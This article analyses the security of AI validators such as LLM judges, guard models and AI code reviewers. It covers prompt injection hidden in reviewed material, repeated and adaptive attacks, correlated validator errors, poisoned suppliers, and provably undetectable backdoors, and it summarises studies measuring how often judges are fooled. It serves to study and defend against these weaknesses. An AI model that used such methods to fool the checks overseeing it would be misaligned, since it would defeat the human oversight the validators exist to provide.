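# The security of AI validators and of the vendors that supply them

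## What AI validators do and where they can be attacked

An AI validator is an automated component that allows or blocks an AI system's output. The output may be a reply to a customer, a change to a program, or a command that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) is about to run. Companies use validators because their AI systems produce more output than people can check. Many buy the validator as a service or download it from a public site, so its reliability depends on outside suppliers as well as on its accuracy. An attacker who misleads or alters a validator can make it allow the outputs that the company installed it to block.

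### The main kinds

An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to score or approve a text. *TrustJudge* (2025), a study of inconsistent verdicts, prints a typical prompt. The judge must compare two AI assistants' answers to a question and end with one letter in square brackets: A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Other judges rate a single output. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, gives an example from the company's own code. The judge rated a change to the colours in a style sheet "LOW" risk, with the rationale "CSS-only theme changes".

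Developers train a guard model for the narrower task of classifying inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed. In a chatbot, it might label a drafted reply "unsafe". GitHub, the site where many companies store and review their code, has a similar classifier for passwords and access keys that people leave in code by mistake. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*, this classifier judges a suspected secret by how the surrounding code uses it. It should return "secret" for a line that logs in to a database with a plain-text password.

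An AI code reviewer is a model or agent that inspects a proposed code change and approves or rejects it. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes a search page that pastes a visitor's words directly into a database query, so a visitor could type words that the database runs as a command. This flaw is known as SQL injection. The reviewer flags the line and suggests a query that treats the search term only as data.

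The rule set consists of the written policies, prompts, patterns and thresholds that a validator applies. Some rules need no model. GitHub's 17 November notice, *Copilot code review* (2026), lists more than 500 types of secret that fixed text patterns can find. If a line contains a string in the format of a known provider's key, the validator issues a warning. Copilot also uses models to find secrets that have no recognisable format, so one commercial reviewer can contain several kinds of validator.

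### The judge as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies selected from 863, define a judge as a function. Without its subscripts the formula is

R = P(X, C)

X is the material under judgment. C is the evaluation context: instructions, criteria, worked examples, earlier conversation. P is the language model, whose parameters training has fixed. R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. With one item in X the judge gives an absolute rating, with two a preference, with more a ranking. Inside the model, each possible verdict receives a score given X and C, and the highest score wins. For a validator with two verdicts this means that it approves whenever

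S(approve | X, C) > S(reject | X, C)

An attacker therefore has no need to make the model certain of anything. Moving "approve" slightly ahead of "reject" is enough.

A language model receives X and C as one text, although the formula keeps them separate. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) represents this joining as an explicit operation, which may put X at the beginning, middle or end of C. The company writes C but rarely writes X, because a validator examines what other people or systems have produced. Anyone who wants a bad output approved will usually have written at least part of X. Prompt injection is text in X that the model treats as an instruction, as though it belonged to C.

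Newer judges also collect evidence themselves. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts older judges, which get a fixed X and C, with agents that look for more. The extra evidence can improve the verdict. In an example from GitHub, one AI reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, and a second reviewer dropped the warning after finding in another file that the app already handled this. But an attacker may have written some of the additional files or web pages that the judge reads.

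R can also leak information. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) divides a judge's output into a result, an explanation and feedback. The explanation that an honest programmer uses to repair code can also help a dishonest one revise an attack. An attack revised in response to the validator's verdicts or explanations is called an adaptive attack.

### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

Suppose a validator examines 1,000 changes, of which 100 ought to fail.

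| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be accepted | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Should be rejected | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The wrong-acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the validator accepts, here 12 of 100, or 12%. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Those 45 mistakes are also 34% of the 133 rejections in the table, so a vendor could truthfully publish either 5% or 34%, depending on the denominator.

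Published work names these errors in opposite ways, because "positive" can mean either verdict. For a validator that looks for bugs, a false positive is a warning about sound code, which is a wrong rejection. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* uses the term this way. For a judge that marks answers as correct, a false positive is a wrong acceptance. Papers on attacks often give an "attack success rate" instead, which is a wrong-acceptance rate if success means that the validator approved the attacker's material. A "false positive rate" cannot be interpreted without knowing which verdict the study counted as positive.

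Real reviewers make both errors often, even when nobody is attacking them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's estimates for three tiers of its reviewer. Max, the most thorough, caught 67% of issues, Balanced 61% and Lite 57%, so they missed roughly a third to two fifths. These are shares of issues, and a reviewer that missed one issue in a change might still have rejected the change for another. Balanced was the most accurate, with 75% of its comments pointing to real problems. Like the 34% above, that figure is a share of comments, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects a change.

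A company can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed bugs, or the reverse. Copilot's Lite tier has four reviewers vote and publishes a warning only if enough of them raise it, which filters out noise but also drops warnings about real bugs that only one reviewer spotted. Vercel prefers false alarms, reasoning that a mistaken "HIGH" risk rating causes one unnecessary review, while a mistaken "LOW" ships risky code that no one has looked at. Its judge rated 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as HIGH, against 0.2% of styling changes. But the judge defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which favours an author who is good at hiding that evidence.

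These rates don't predict how well a validator performs against an attacker, because they were measured on ordinary changes and an attacker will submit an unusual one that passes.

### A company with three validators

Suppose a company that runs an online shop uses a coding agent to write most changes to the shop's software. The agent submits each change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version. A pull request that passes three checks merges without a person reading it.

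An employee writes a short task asking for a product search. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request that links to the task. An AI code reviewer running on a vendor's servers checks it first. The reviewer receives the changed lines, the agent's description, the linked task and the company's review instructions, and it finds that the search page is vulnerable to SQL injection. The agent rewrites the query, and the reviewer approves the second version. Next, a guard model, which the company downloaded from a public site and runs on its own machine, classifies the new code as free of malicious behaviour. Finally, the company's rule set requires both approvals, searches for access keys, and sends any change to the payment files to a person. The search page touches no payment files, so the change merges.

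Products already on sale work much like this. Help Net Security reports that since October 2025 GitHub's coding agent has scanned the code it writes for flaws and exposed keys, checked new outside components against a list of known vulnerabilities, and tried to fix the problem when a check failed. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer could fully review that agent's pull requests. Three checks in a row protect less than three independent checks would if they tend to miss the same changes.

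### Five points of attack

An attacker who wants to get bad code into the shop can target the material under review (X in the formula), the rule set (C), the model's training (the parameters of P), the package or update channel, or the vendor's service and credentials. The last two let the attacker replace P entirely or issue R without it.

Anyone whose text the validator reads can reach the material under review. In the shop's case, this includes the coding agent itself, if someone has steered it, and whoever wrote the task or the outside code that the agent copied. Each extra source that the reviewer consults adds to the people who can do this. Copilot's reviewer reads linked tasks, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and a preview feature lets it read related public repositories, the project folders of other teams. The attacker gains approval for one change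 and can try again after a refusal. When PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, planned automatic approval in May 2026, it confined the plan to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, because the method "is predicated on trust of the author" (PyTorch, 2026).

Control of the rule set is worth more, since one edit can loosen the check for every later change. Administrators have that control, as does anyone who takes over an administrator's account. The author of a change may also have some. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes its custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that teams can try out new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore also write part of the instructions used to review it. Administrators can switch custom instructions off, according to GitHub's *Copilot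 code review* (2026), an earlier notice dated 6 November. Vendors can change the rules as well. In July 2026 a GitHub product began adding a rule to customers' repositories that requested an AI review of each pull request. GitHub (2026) reversed this after customers objected that the choice should be theirs. That rule only added a review, but a vendor that can add a rule could also weaken one through error or intrusion.

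The shop did not train its guard model. Whoever supplied the training data, ran the training, or adjusted the model before publishing it could have planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. The attacker could then get past the guard whenever they used the trigger, and the shop would have trouble noticing, because the model would perform normally on any test that lacks it. Customers have much less influence over a vendor's later versions. GitHub asks users to rate its reviewer's comments and uses the ratings to improve the product. If such ratings are used in training, a customer who keeps marking down sound warnings would push the reviewer towards omitting them, though one customer among thousands would have little effect.

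A downloaded validator is a package containing the model's files, the program that loads them, and other components that program needs. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account, the machine that builds the package or the download site can replace any of these. An altered program can do more harm than return false verdicts, because it runs inside the shop's own systems, alongside source code and possibly passwords. Customers who install updates automatically will all receive it.

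The vendor's reviewer stays on the vendor's servers, so the shop cannot inspect it and has to trust the vendor. A dishonest employee or an intruder there could change verdicts for many customers at once and read the private code they submit. Stolen credentials would be enough to attack a single customer. If the shop's systems accept any approval that carries the vendor's access token, a thief with that token can post an approval directly, without using the model. The vendor can also change P with no attacker involved. Copilot may switch to another eligible model when the preferred one is unavailable, so a customer's tests of the preferred model may not cover the verdict it receives. A validator's supply chain is all the people, accounts, code, models, data and services through which it reaches its user. The compromise of Guardrails AI, a supplier of validation software, showed that attacks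 on this chain happen in practice.

### How much depends on the verdicts

Until recently, most AI reviewers only commented, and a person decided whether to approve the change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number that a repository requires before merging. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. New changes cancel the approval, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. The feature could be widely used, since Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, by GitHub's own count, and over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request.

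Several companies let AI validators approve some of their own code changes without human review. At Vercel, the judge's LOW verdict satisfies the approval requirement, and 58% of pull requests in the company's largest repository merge that way. Meta's system RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post on the company's figures. The post puts the rate of production incidents at one-fiftieth of that for code that people reviewed, but RADAR merges only changes that it rates as low-risk, which may explain much of the gap. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch has since released an open-source version, GreenLight. Anthropic uses a classifier to sort changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, into three risk tiers, and changes in the lowest tier need no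 human approval once the automated reviews pass. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the company's account, adds that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by over 40%. The companies reported all of these results themselves, and a count of undone changes leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

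Validators also judge actions. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that, since 26 October 2026, Copilot users have been able to let a language model assess an agent's requests to run commands, open files or visit web addresses. Requests that the model rates as clearly safe proceed at once, and a person decides on the rest.

It is unclear how typical this is. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% of 377 engineers and managers surveyed said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Activity records from more than 700 software companies show a smaller role for AI. According to UA.News' *AI agents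 increased code volume, not software releases*, a second-hand report of a Harvard study, 80% of the companies used some AI in code review by March 2026, but AI agents left only 23.3% of the review comments.

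## What theory says about validators and their suppliers

The AI reviewer in the shop example stopped a search page that pasted a visitor's words into a database query. A validator that pastes the material under review into its own prompt has a similar weakness, and no one has found a complete fix for it.

### Why a prompt has no enforced boundary

A programmer repairs the search page with a prepared statement, writing the query with a placeholder for the search term and having the program send the term to the database separately. The manual of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, describes a function that separates values from the command string in this way. The search term has no effect on which command the database runs, so a visitor who types a command merely searches for that text. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a security non-profit, says the database will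 then always distinguish code from data, whatever the visitor enters. This protection covers only the parts of a query that can be sent separately, and GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) points out that some parts cannot.

A language model receives the company's instructions and the material under review as a single run of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separate channel for data, and predicts the next token from all of them together. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a validator that scores CVs for a recruiter. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. David C writes that developers may never be able to prevent such attacks as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

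Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to turn this observation into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers. They require a model's decisions to depend only on what the untrusted text means. A validator must therefore give the same verdict on two texts with the same meaning, even if the author of one has re-encoded it or added meaningless characters.

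Their argument has three steps. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same vector whether the company or an attacker wrote it. The vectors therefore do not always reveal who wrote what. If either origin is equally likely, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie on a scale from 0 to 1. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser errs 5% of the time, and it never errs only if the two sets have no overlap at all. Next, the attacker's vectors feed into the calculation of the verdict, as they must, because a validator that ignored the material could not judge it. Finally, developers can train a model on only finitely many wordings, while an attacker can express one meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways. Good behaviour on the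 training examples therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

This supports a narrower claim than the paper's theorem, which uses the word "impossible". An untested wording may still get the right verdict, and both models that Pant and colleagues tried refused all five of their attacks. The first step also has a gap, because they prove the overlap only for the initial vectors and assume it deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects its position and the surrounding text.

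Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models keep instructions and data apart by inserting a short side question into one or the other. In one item, the model had to classify the mood of a paragraph about a product launch, and the side question asked what a group of crows is called. If the output contained the word "murder", the model had answered it. Among the items where a model answers the question when it is in the instructions, the separation score is the share where it ignores the same question when it is in the data. No model scored high on the set of 9,160 items. Those models are now old, and the questions were harmless, so the result shows only that they confused instructions with data when no one was attacking them.

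*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens inside the model, so that from the first layer onward the model has a marker showing which tokens are instructions. This improved separation scores even without safety training, and an attacker cannot forge the rotation in typed text. But the data still enter the calculation of the verdict, and training still determines what the model does with the marker, so *ASIDE* makes a successful attack less likely but gives no guarantee like the database's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around separation that relies on the model. The conjecture is based on a record of broken defences, and no one has proved it.

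Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave validators exposed in a way that databases are not. A validator has to assess the material it reads, so whoever wrote that material can mislead it with a false comment or an invented test result that contains no instructions. A database can store the same falsehoods without harm because it doesn't have to assess whether they are true. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise concludes that separation would stop many prompt injections but probably not all of them.

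### Repeated attempts

Without a guarantee, a company depends on a low error rate, and an attacker can usually try more than once. Let p be the wrong-acceptance rate. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a validator wrongly accepts 2% of bad changes, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.98^50). That chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. To keep the chance over 50 attempts down to 1%, the company would need a wrong-acceptance rate of about 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 bad changes, and confirming a rate that low would take a very large test.

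Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If 2% of bad changes always pass and the other 98% never do, an attacker who submits one change 50 times succeeds only 2% of the time, because every verdict repeats the first. An attacker who revises the change after each refusal may succeed much more than 64% of the time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that when the boundary between instructions and data is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser, a program that automatically searches for inputs that break that boundary.

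A company can control how many attempts an attacker gets. With five attempts, an attacker gets past the same validator, which lets through 2% of attempts, about 10% of the time. David C advises companies to log failed attempts and respond to them, since attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

### Two validators that fail together

A company might add a second validator and require both to approve each change. Suppose each wrongly accepts 5% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad changes.

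Correlation raises that figure. Score each validator 1 when it wrongly accepts a bad change and 0 when it does not. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both validators err, minus p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5 this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. That is ten times the independent figure. Once the first validator has accepted a bad change, the second accepts it more than half the time. Combining this with the formula for repeated attempts gives the attacker's chances, again on the assumption that the attempts are independent of one another:

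| Validators, each with 5% wrong acceptance | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 2.6% | 23% | 74% |
| Two, correlation 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |
| Two, independent | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |

A shared base model is an obvious cause of correlated errors. Two vendors may adapt the same language model and sell the results under different names, and wording that misleads the original model may well mislead both products. Shared training data can have the same effect, for instance if its labellers missed a whole class of flaw. Two reviewers that see only the changed lines will both miss a problem in another file.

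Errors can also correlate when the validators have nothing in common, because some flaws are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose 90% of bad changes are so easy that neither validator ever misses them, and the other 10% are so hard that each validator misses half, independently of the other. Each validator then wrongly accepts 5% of bad changes. Both miss a quarter of the hard changes, which is 2.5% of all bad changes, and the correlation between their errors is 0.47. An attacker will choose from the hard changes, where the pair fails a quarter of the time. Buying from unrelated vendors therefore helps less than the product of the two error rates suggests. A company can learn how much it helps only by running both validators on the same material, as experiments with committees of models do.

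### What Cohen proved about detecting viruses

No validator that inspects programs can be improved enough to eliminate every error. Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can always decide correctly whether another program is a virus, meaning one that infects other programs.

The proof assumes that a perfect virus detector exists and derives a contradiction. Someone with such a detector could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other programs, so it is one. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

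The same reasoning applies to other behaviour that a program may or may not perform, such as copying passwords. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists several such problems in the analysis of malicious software, including detecting behaviour that starts only when triggered. No AI code reviewer can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every program it reads.

The theorem applies only to a detector that must handle any program, always answer, and never err in either direction. A company can do well by relaxing one of these requirements. A validator that rejects everything never wrongly accepts a change, and a useful one might accept only a restricted kind of change, such as edits to colours in a style sheet, and reject or refer the rest. Cohen pointed out that a defender can build a detector for any particular virus, and might tolerate false alarms and some missed viruses to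 catch most of them. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) takes a similar view of what works in practice. The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so it is compatible with a reviewer that misses a third of flaws and with one that misses one in a million.

Cohen also showed how easily an attacker can get round a known check. In his example, a detector looked for a fixed number in a program's first line, and the attacker could defeat it by dropping one digit. He concluded that users should not all rely on the same defence, since a single virus might then defeat them all.

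### Filters that have less time than the model

Cohen's argument is about programs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters on a language model's input and output text. Its results depend on computing time and on cryptographic assumptions that most specialists believe but no one has proved.

Their main theorem is that, for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter's designers may query the model while they train the filter, but the filter cannot see the model's internals when it is in use. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that no one can open without a set amount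 of computation, even with many machines working in parallel. Only the model runs long enough to do that computation.

Further theorems apply even to filters that are not faster than the model. If the model secretly shares a key with the attacker, no efficient prompt filter works. "Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. That is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles.

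The theorem on outputs bears more directly on validators. For every language model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem assumes that the filter cannot consult the standard of harm and, again, that time-lock puzzles exist.

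Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem behaves in a contrived way, and that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. The shop can easily check whether a change contains an access key in a known format, but it would struggle to judge the paper's example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. The prompt theorem also needs a large variety of innocent prompts, so it does not cover an interface that accepts only a short list of commands.

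They conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe, but they proved only that some models defeat every filter of the kinds described. Whether models in use are among them is an open question.

The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that a company with a trusted filter that strong might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. The objection is weaker when checking an output is easier than producing it. Running a test on a program takes less skill than writing the program, for example, so a modest validator can still be useful.

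### Thompson's compiler

A validator's supplier can corrupt its verdicts without using any specially crafted input. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an early version of this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He considered the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code that computers run.

An attacker first alters the compiler to add a backdoor whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The login program's source shows nothing wrong, but the alteration is still visible in the compiler's source. The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling this altered source once, the attacker can restore the compiler's original source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the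 corrupt compiler produces another corrupt compiler, which still adds the backdoor to the login program.

Cohen, writing the same year, did not know whether anyone had carried out this attack. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes, reports that Thompson later confirmed he had done so inside his own organisation. According to the notes, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and while fixing the growth accidentally stopped the attack from being copied into new versions. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, a small programming mistake exposed the attack.

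Reading a validator's source code does not establish what the installed program does, because someone who controls the tools that built the downloaded package could have added code to it. The attack requires a tool that can recognise its target. Cohen proposed to defeat it by rewriting the login program and the compiler so differently that the hidden code would fail to recognise them. A buyer who builds a package with unrelated tools has a similar advantage.

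A buyer has fewer ways to check a trained model. Nobody writes its parameters by hand, so there is no readable source to compare them with, and few buyers could repeat the training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer could hide in those parameters. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. A validator with two verdicts is also a classifier, so the shop's guard model could contain the same kind of backdoor.

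In their definition, a dishonest training procedure produces a classifier h and a key. A second procedure takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ close to x that h classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier. They prove two theorems, which differ in what the tester can see.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
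|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Verdicts on inputs of the tester's choice | Architecture, parameters and training data |
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems on lattices or graphs are hard |
| Can an observer reuse the backdoor? | No | Yes, after seeing one altered input |

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures. The corrupt classifier behaves exactly like the honest one unless part of the input is a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. A tester without the key has no practical way to find an input on which the two differ. A tester who could read the classifier's code might notice the extra signature check, because the basic version does not hide it.

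The white-box theorem is stronger because even a tester with complete access cannot tell that the network has been tampered with. It covers two kinds of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. For one of the two kinds of network, finding the pattern would be as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of that problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

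An outsider who can only corrupt training data is in a weaker position than the trainer. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor solely through the labels on training examples. If ordinary training can learn the hidden trigger rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Consistent with this, in experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

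The result offers limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a buyer who suspects nothing has none. Kaneko also doesn't prove anything about detecting or removing a backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover a supplier who sets the parameters directly or controls the randomness of training, which are the methods Goldwasser and colleagues used.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

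If a buyer cannot detect a backdoor, the buyer might still disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways, each with a gap.

The buyer could demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the white-box attack changes only those. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The method suits a buyer who specifies the training and rents only computing power, but most buyers of validators pay for the vendor's expertise and have no procedure to specify.

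The buyer could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same outputs as before and doesn't change when trained further by gradient descent, the standard method. A buyer who saw that training had no effect would have reason to be suspicious, but the backdoor would still be there.

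A third method works while the classifier is in use. The buyer runs the classifier on each input several times, adding different random noise each time, and averages the results, so two inputs close together get nearly the same verdict. This disables any backdoor whose adjustments are much smaller than the noise, and the buyer doesn't need to know how the backdoor works. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and a supplier who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with larger adjustments. The method is easiest to picture for numerical inputs such as loan amounts. Changing one character of a program can alter what it does, so a code reviewer has no obvious equivalent of harmless noise.

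### Why possible backdoors are not evidence of actual ones

All these theorems show that a supplier could plant a backdoor under stated conditions, but they do not show how many suppliers have done so. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept but also write that the risk is "real and likely widespread". They examined no products, so "widespread" can only refer to how many buyers rely on outside trainers.

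The conditions also fit some products better than others. Customers can inspect the weights of a downloaded guard model, but the white-box theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and their developers train them at length after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a hidden pattern of this kind could survive that training. When a reviewer runs on a vendor's servers, customers see only its verdicts, so the black-box theorem applies to them in full.

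Where a theorem applies, a clean test result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose a buyer believes there is a 1% chance that a guard model has one. An efficient test gives practically the same results whether or not the backdoor exists, so the buyer's estimate should still be 1% after the model passes. To change that estimate, the buyer needs evidence about the supplier, such as who had access to the training and what records they kept. A dishonest vendor of a hosted reviewer wouldn't need cryptography, since it controls the verdicts directly.

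## Laboratory tests of how easily validators are misled

None of those theorems gives the wrong-acceptance rate of a particular validator. To estimate that rate, researchers collect outputs that the validator should reject, alter them without removing the fault, and count how many it now accepts. Results range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the attacker may change, how many attempts the attacker gets, and which cases the researchers count.

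### Judges of harmful text

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four published models that label a chatbot's answer safe or harmful. The test used 100 answers, half of which were harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. The table gives each model's false negative rate, which is the share of harmful answers it labelled safe.

| Judge | Answers unaltered | Rewritten as stories | Worst of three kinds of added text |
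|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

For the second column of figures, another language model rewrote every answer as a story. Nobody designed the stories to mislead a judge, and a person who relabelled them agreed with all the original labels. Yet HarmBench's judge wrongly accepted more of the harmful answers, an increase of 24 percentage points. That is 12 more mistakes among only 50 harmful answers, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. LLaMA Guard accepted no more harmful answers than before but wrongly rejected more of the harmless ones. Rewriting the answers as lists had little effect on any judge.

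The last column shows the results of deliberate attacks, which added text to the answers but left the harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate judge before the attacks, but two of the three attacks made it accept all 50 harmful answers. The paper's abstract reports a 100% rate for "some judges", but its results show that rate only for WildGuard. HarmBench's judge had the lowest rate, at 24%, but this rose to 94% when the added text was much longer.

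The remaining attack was a plain prompt injection containing an instruction to approve. It hardly affected the four specialised judges. On Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge, it raised wrong acceptance from 6% to 90%. Wrong rejection also rose, from 16% to 90%, so the injection had mostly reversed the verdicts rather than just making the judge lenient. A test that used only harmful answers would not have detected the rise in wrong rejection.

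An audit published in June 2026 compared several judges with human labels on 596 chatbot answers. A classifier trained for the task missed under 3% of the harmful answers, while three general language models prompted to act as judges missed between 35% and 94%. The auditors then surrounded the harmful text with harmless framing, which reversed between 57% and 100% of the general models' verdicts but at most 6.7% of the classifier's. A reversed verdict is an error only if the altered text is still harmful, so two annotators read 80 of the reversed cases. They found the harmful content still present in all 80, so the true share of reversed cases without it is probably below 4%. However, an attack that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

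*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared many attacks and defences across judge models and prompt templates, the fixed wording into which a company inserts the material under review. Resistance to attack depended heavily on both the model and the template. A company that writes its own template therefore cannot assume that published results for the same model apply to its validator. The study also found previously unreported weaknesses in Alibaba's PAI platform, a commercial service.

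### How the setting changes a rate

The security company Palo Alto Networks publishes its research under the name Unit 42. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a Unit 42 post, claims a 99% success rate in getting past the controls of AI judges built on several widely used kinds of model, but gives no sample size. The post describes an attacker who gets toxic content approved, and it advertises the company's own products as protection.

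In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the research behind the post, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and decide whether the response is correct. Most of the questions were mathematical. The researchers did not try to get past safety filters. They call a wrong acceptance a false positive.

Li and colleagues searched automatically for short strings that change a judge's "no" to a "yes", and tested them in two settings. In the first, the string replaced the whole response, so the judge saw no solution. Six general-purpose models judged four sets of questions, and the rate of wrong acceptance exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. The other two rates were 69% and 79%. In the second setting, the judge saw a complete wrong solution with the string appended. Li and colleagues consider this setting more realistic. An attacker who wants a particular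 bad output approved would have to keep that output in place.

| Judge | Whole response replaced | Text appended to a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 49% to 99.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% to 100% | 27.5% |
| Qwen and Gemma models | 79% to 100% | at most 23% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR (specialised) | 2% to 11% | 0% |
| Master-RM (specialised) | 2% to 10% | 0% |

The counting method also raises the replacement figures. Li and colleagues counted a question as a success if any string in the pool worked, and one pool contained 936 strings. The median success rate of a single string was about 30%. An attacker with one attempt would therefore have a much lower success rate than the headline figure.

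Low rates also depend on the choice of attack. For the specialised judges, the researchers mainly reused strings they had found on other models. One of these judges, General-Verifier, had a false acceptance rate under 4% on every set of questions, but a different type of string raised it to 32% on one set.

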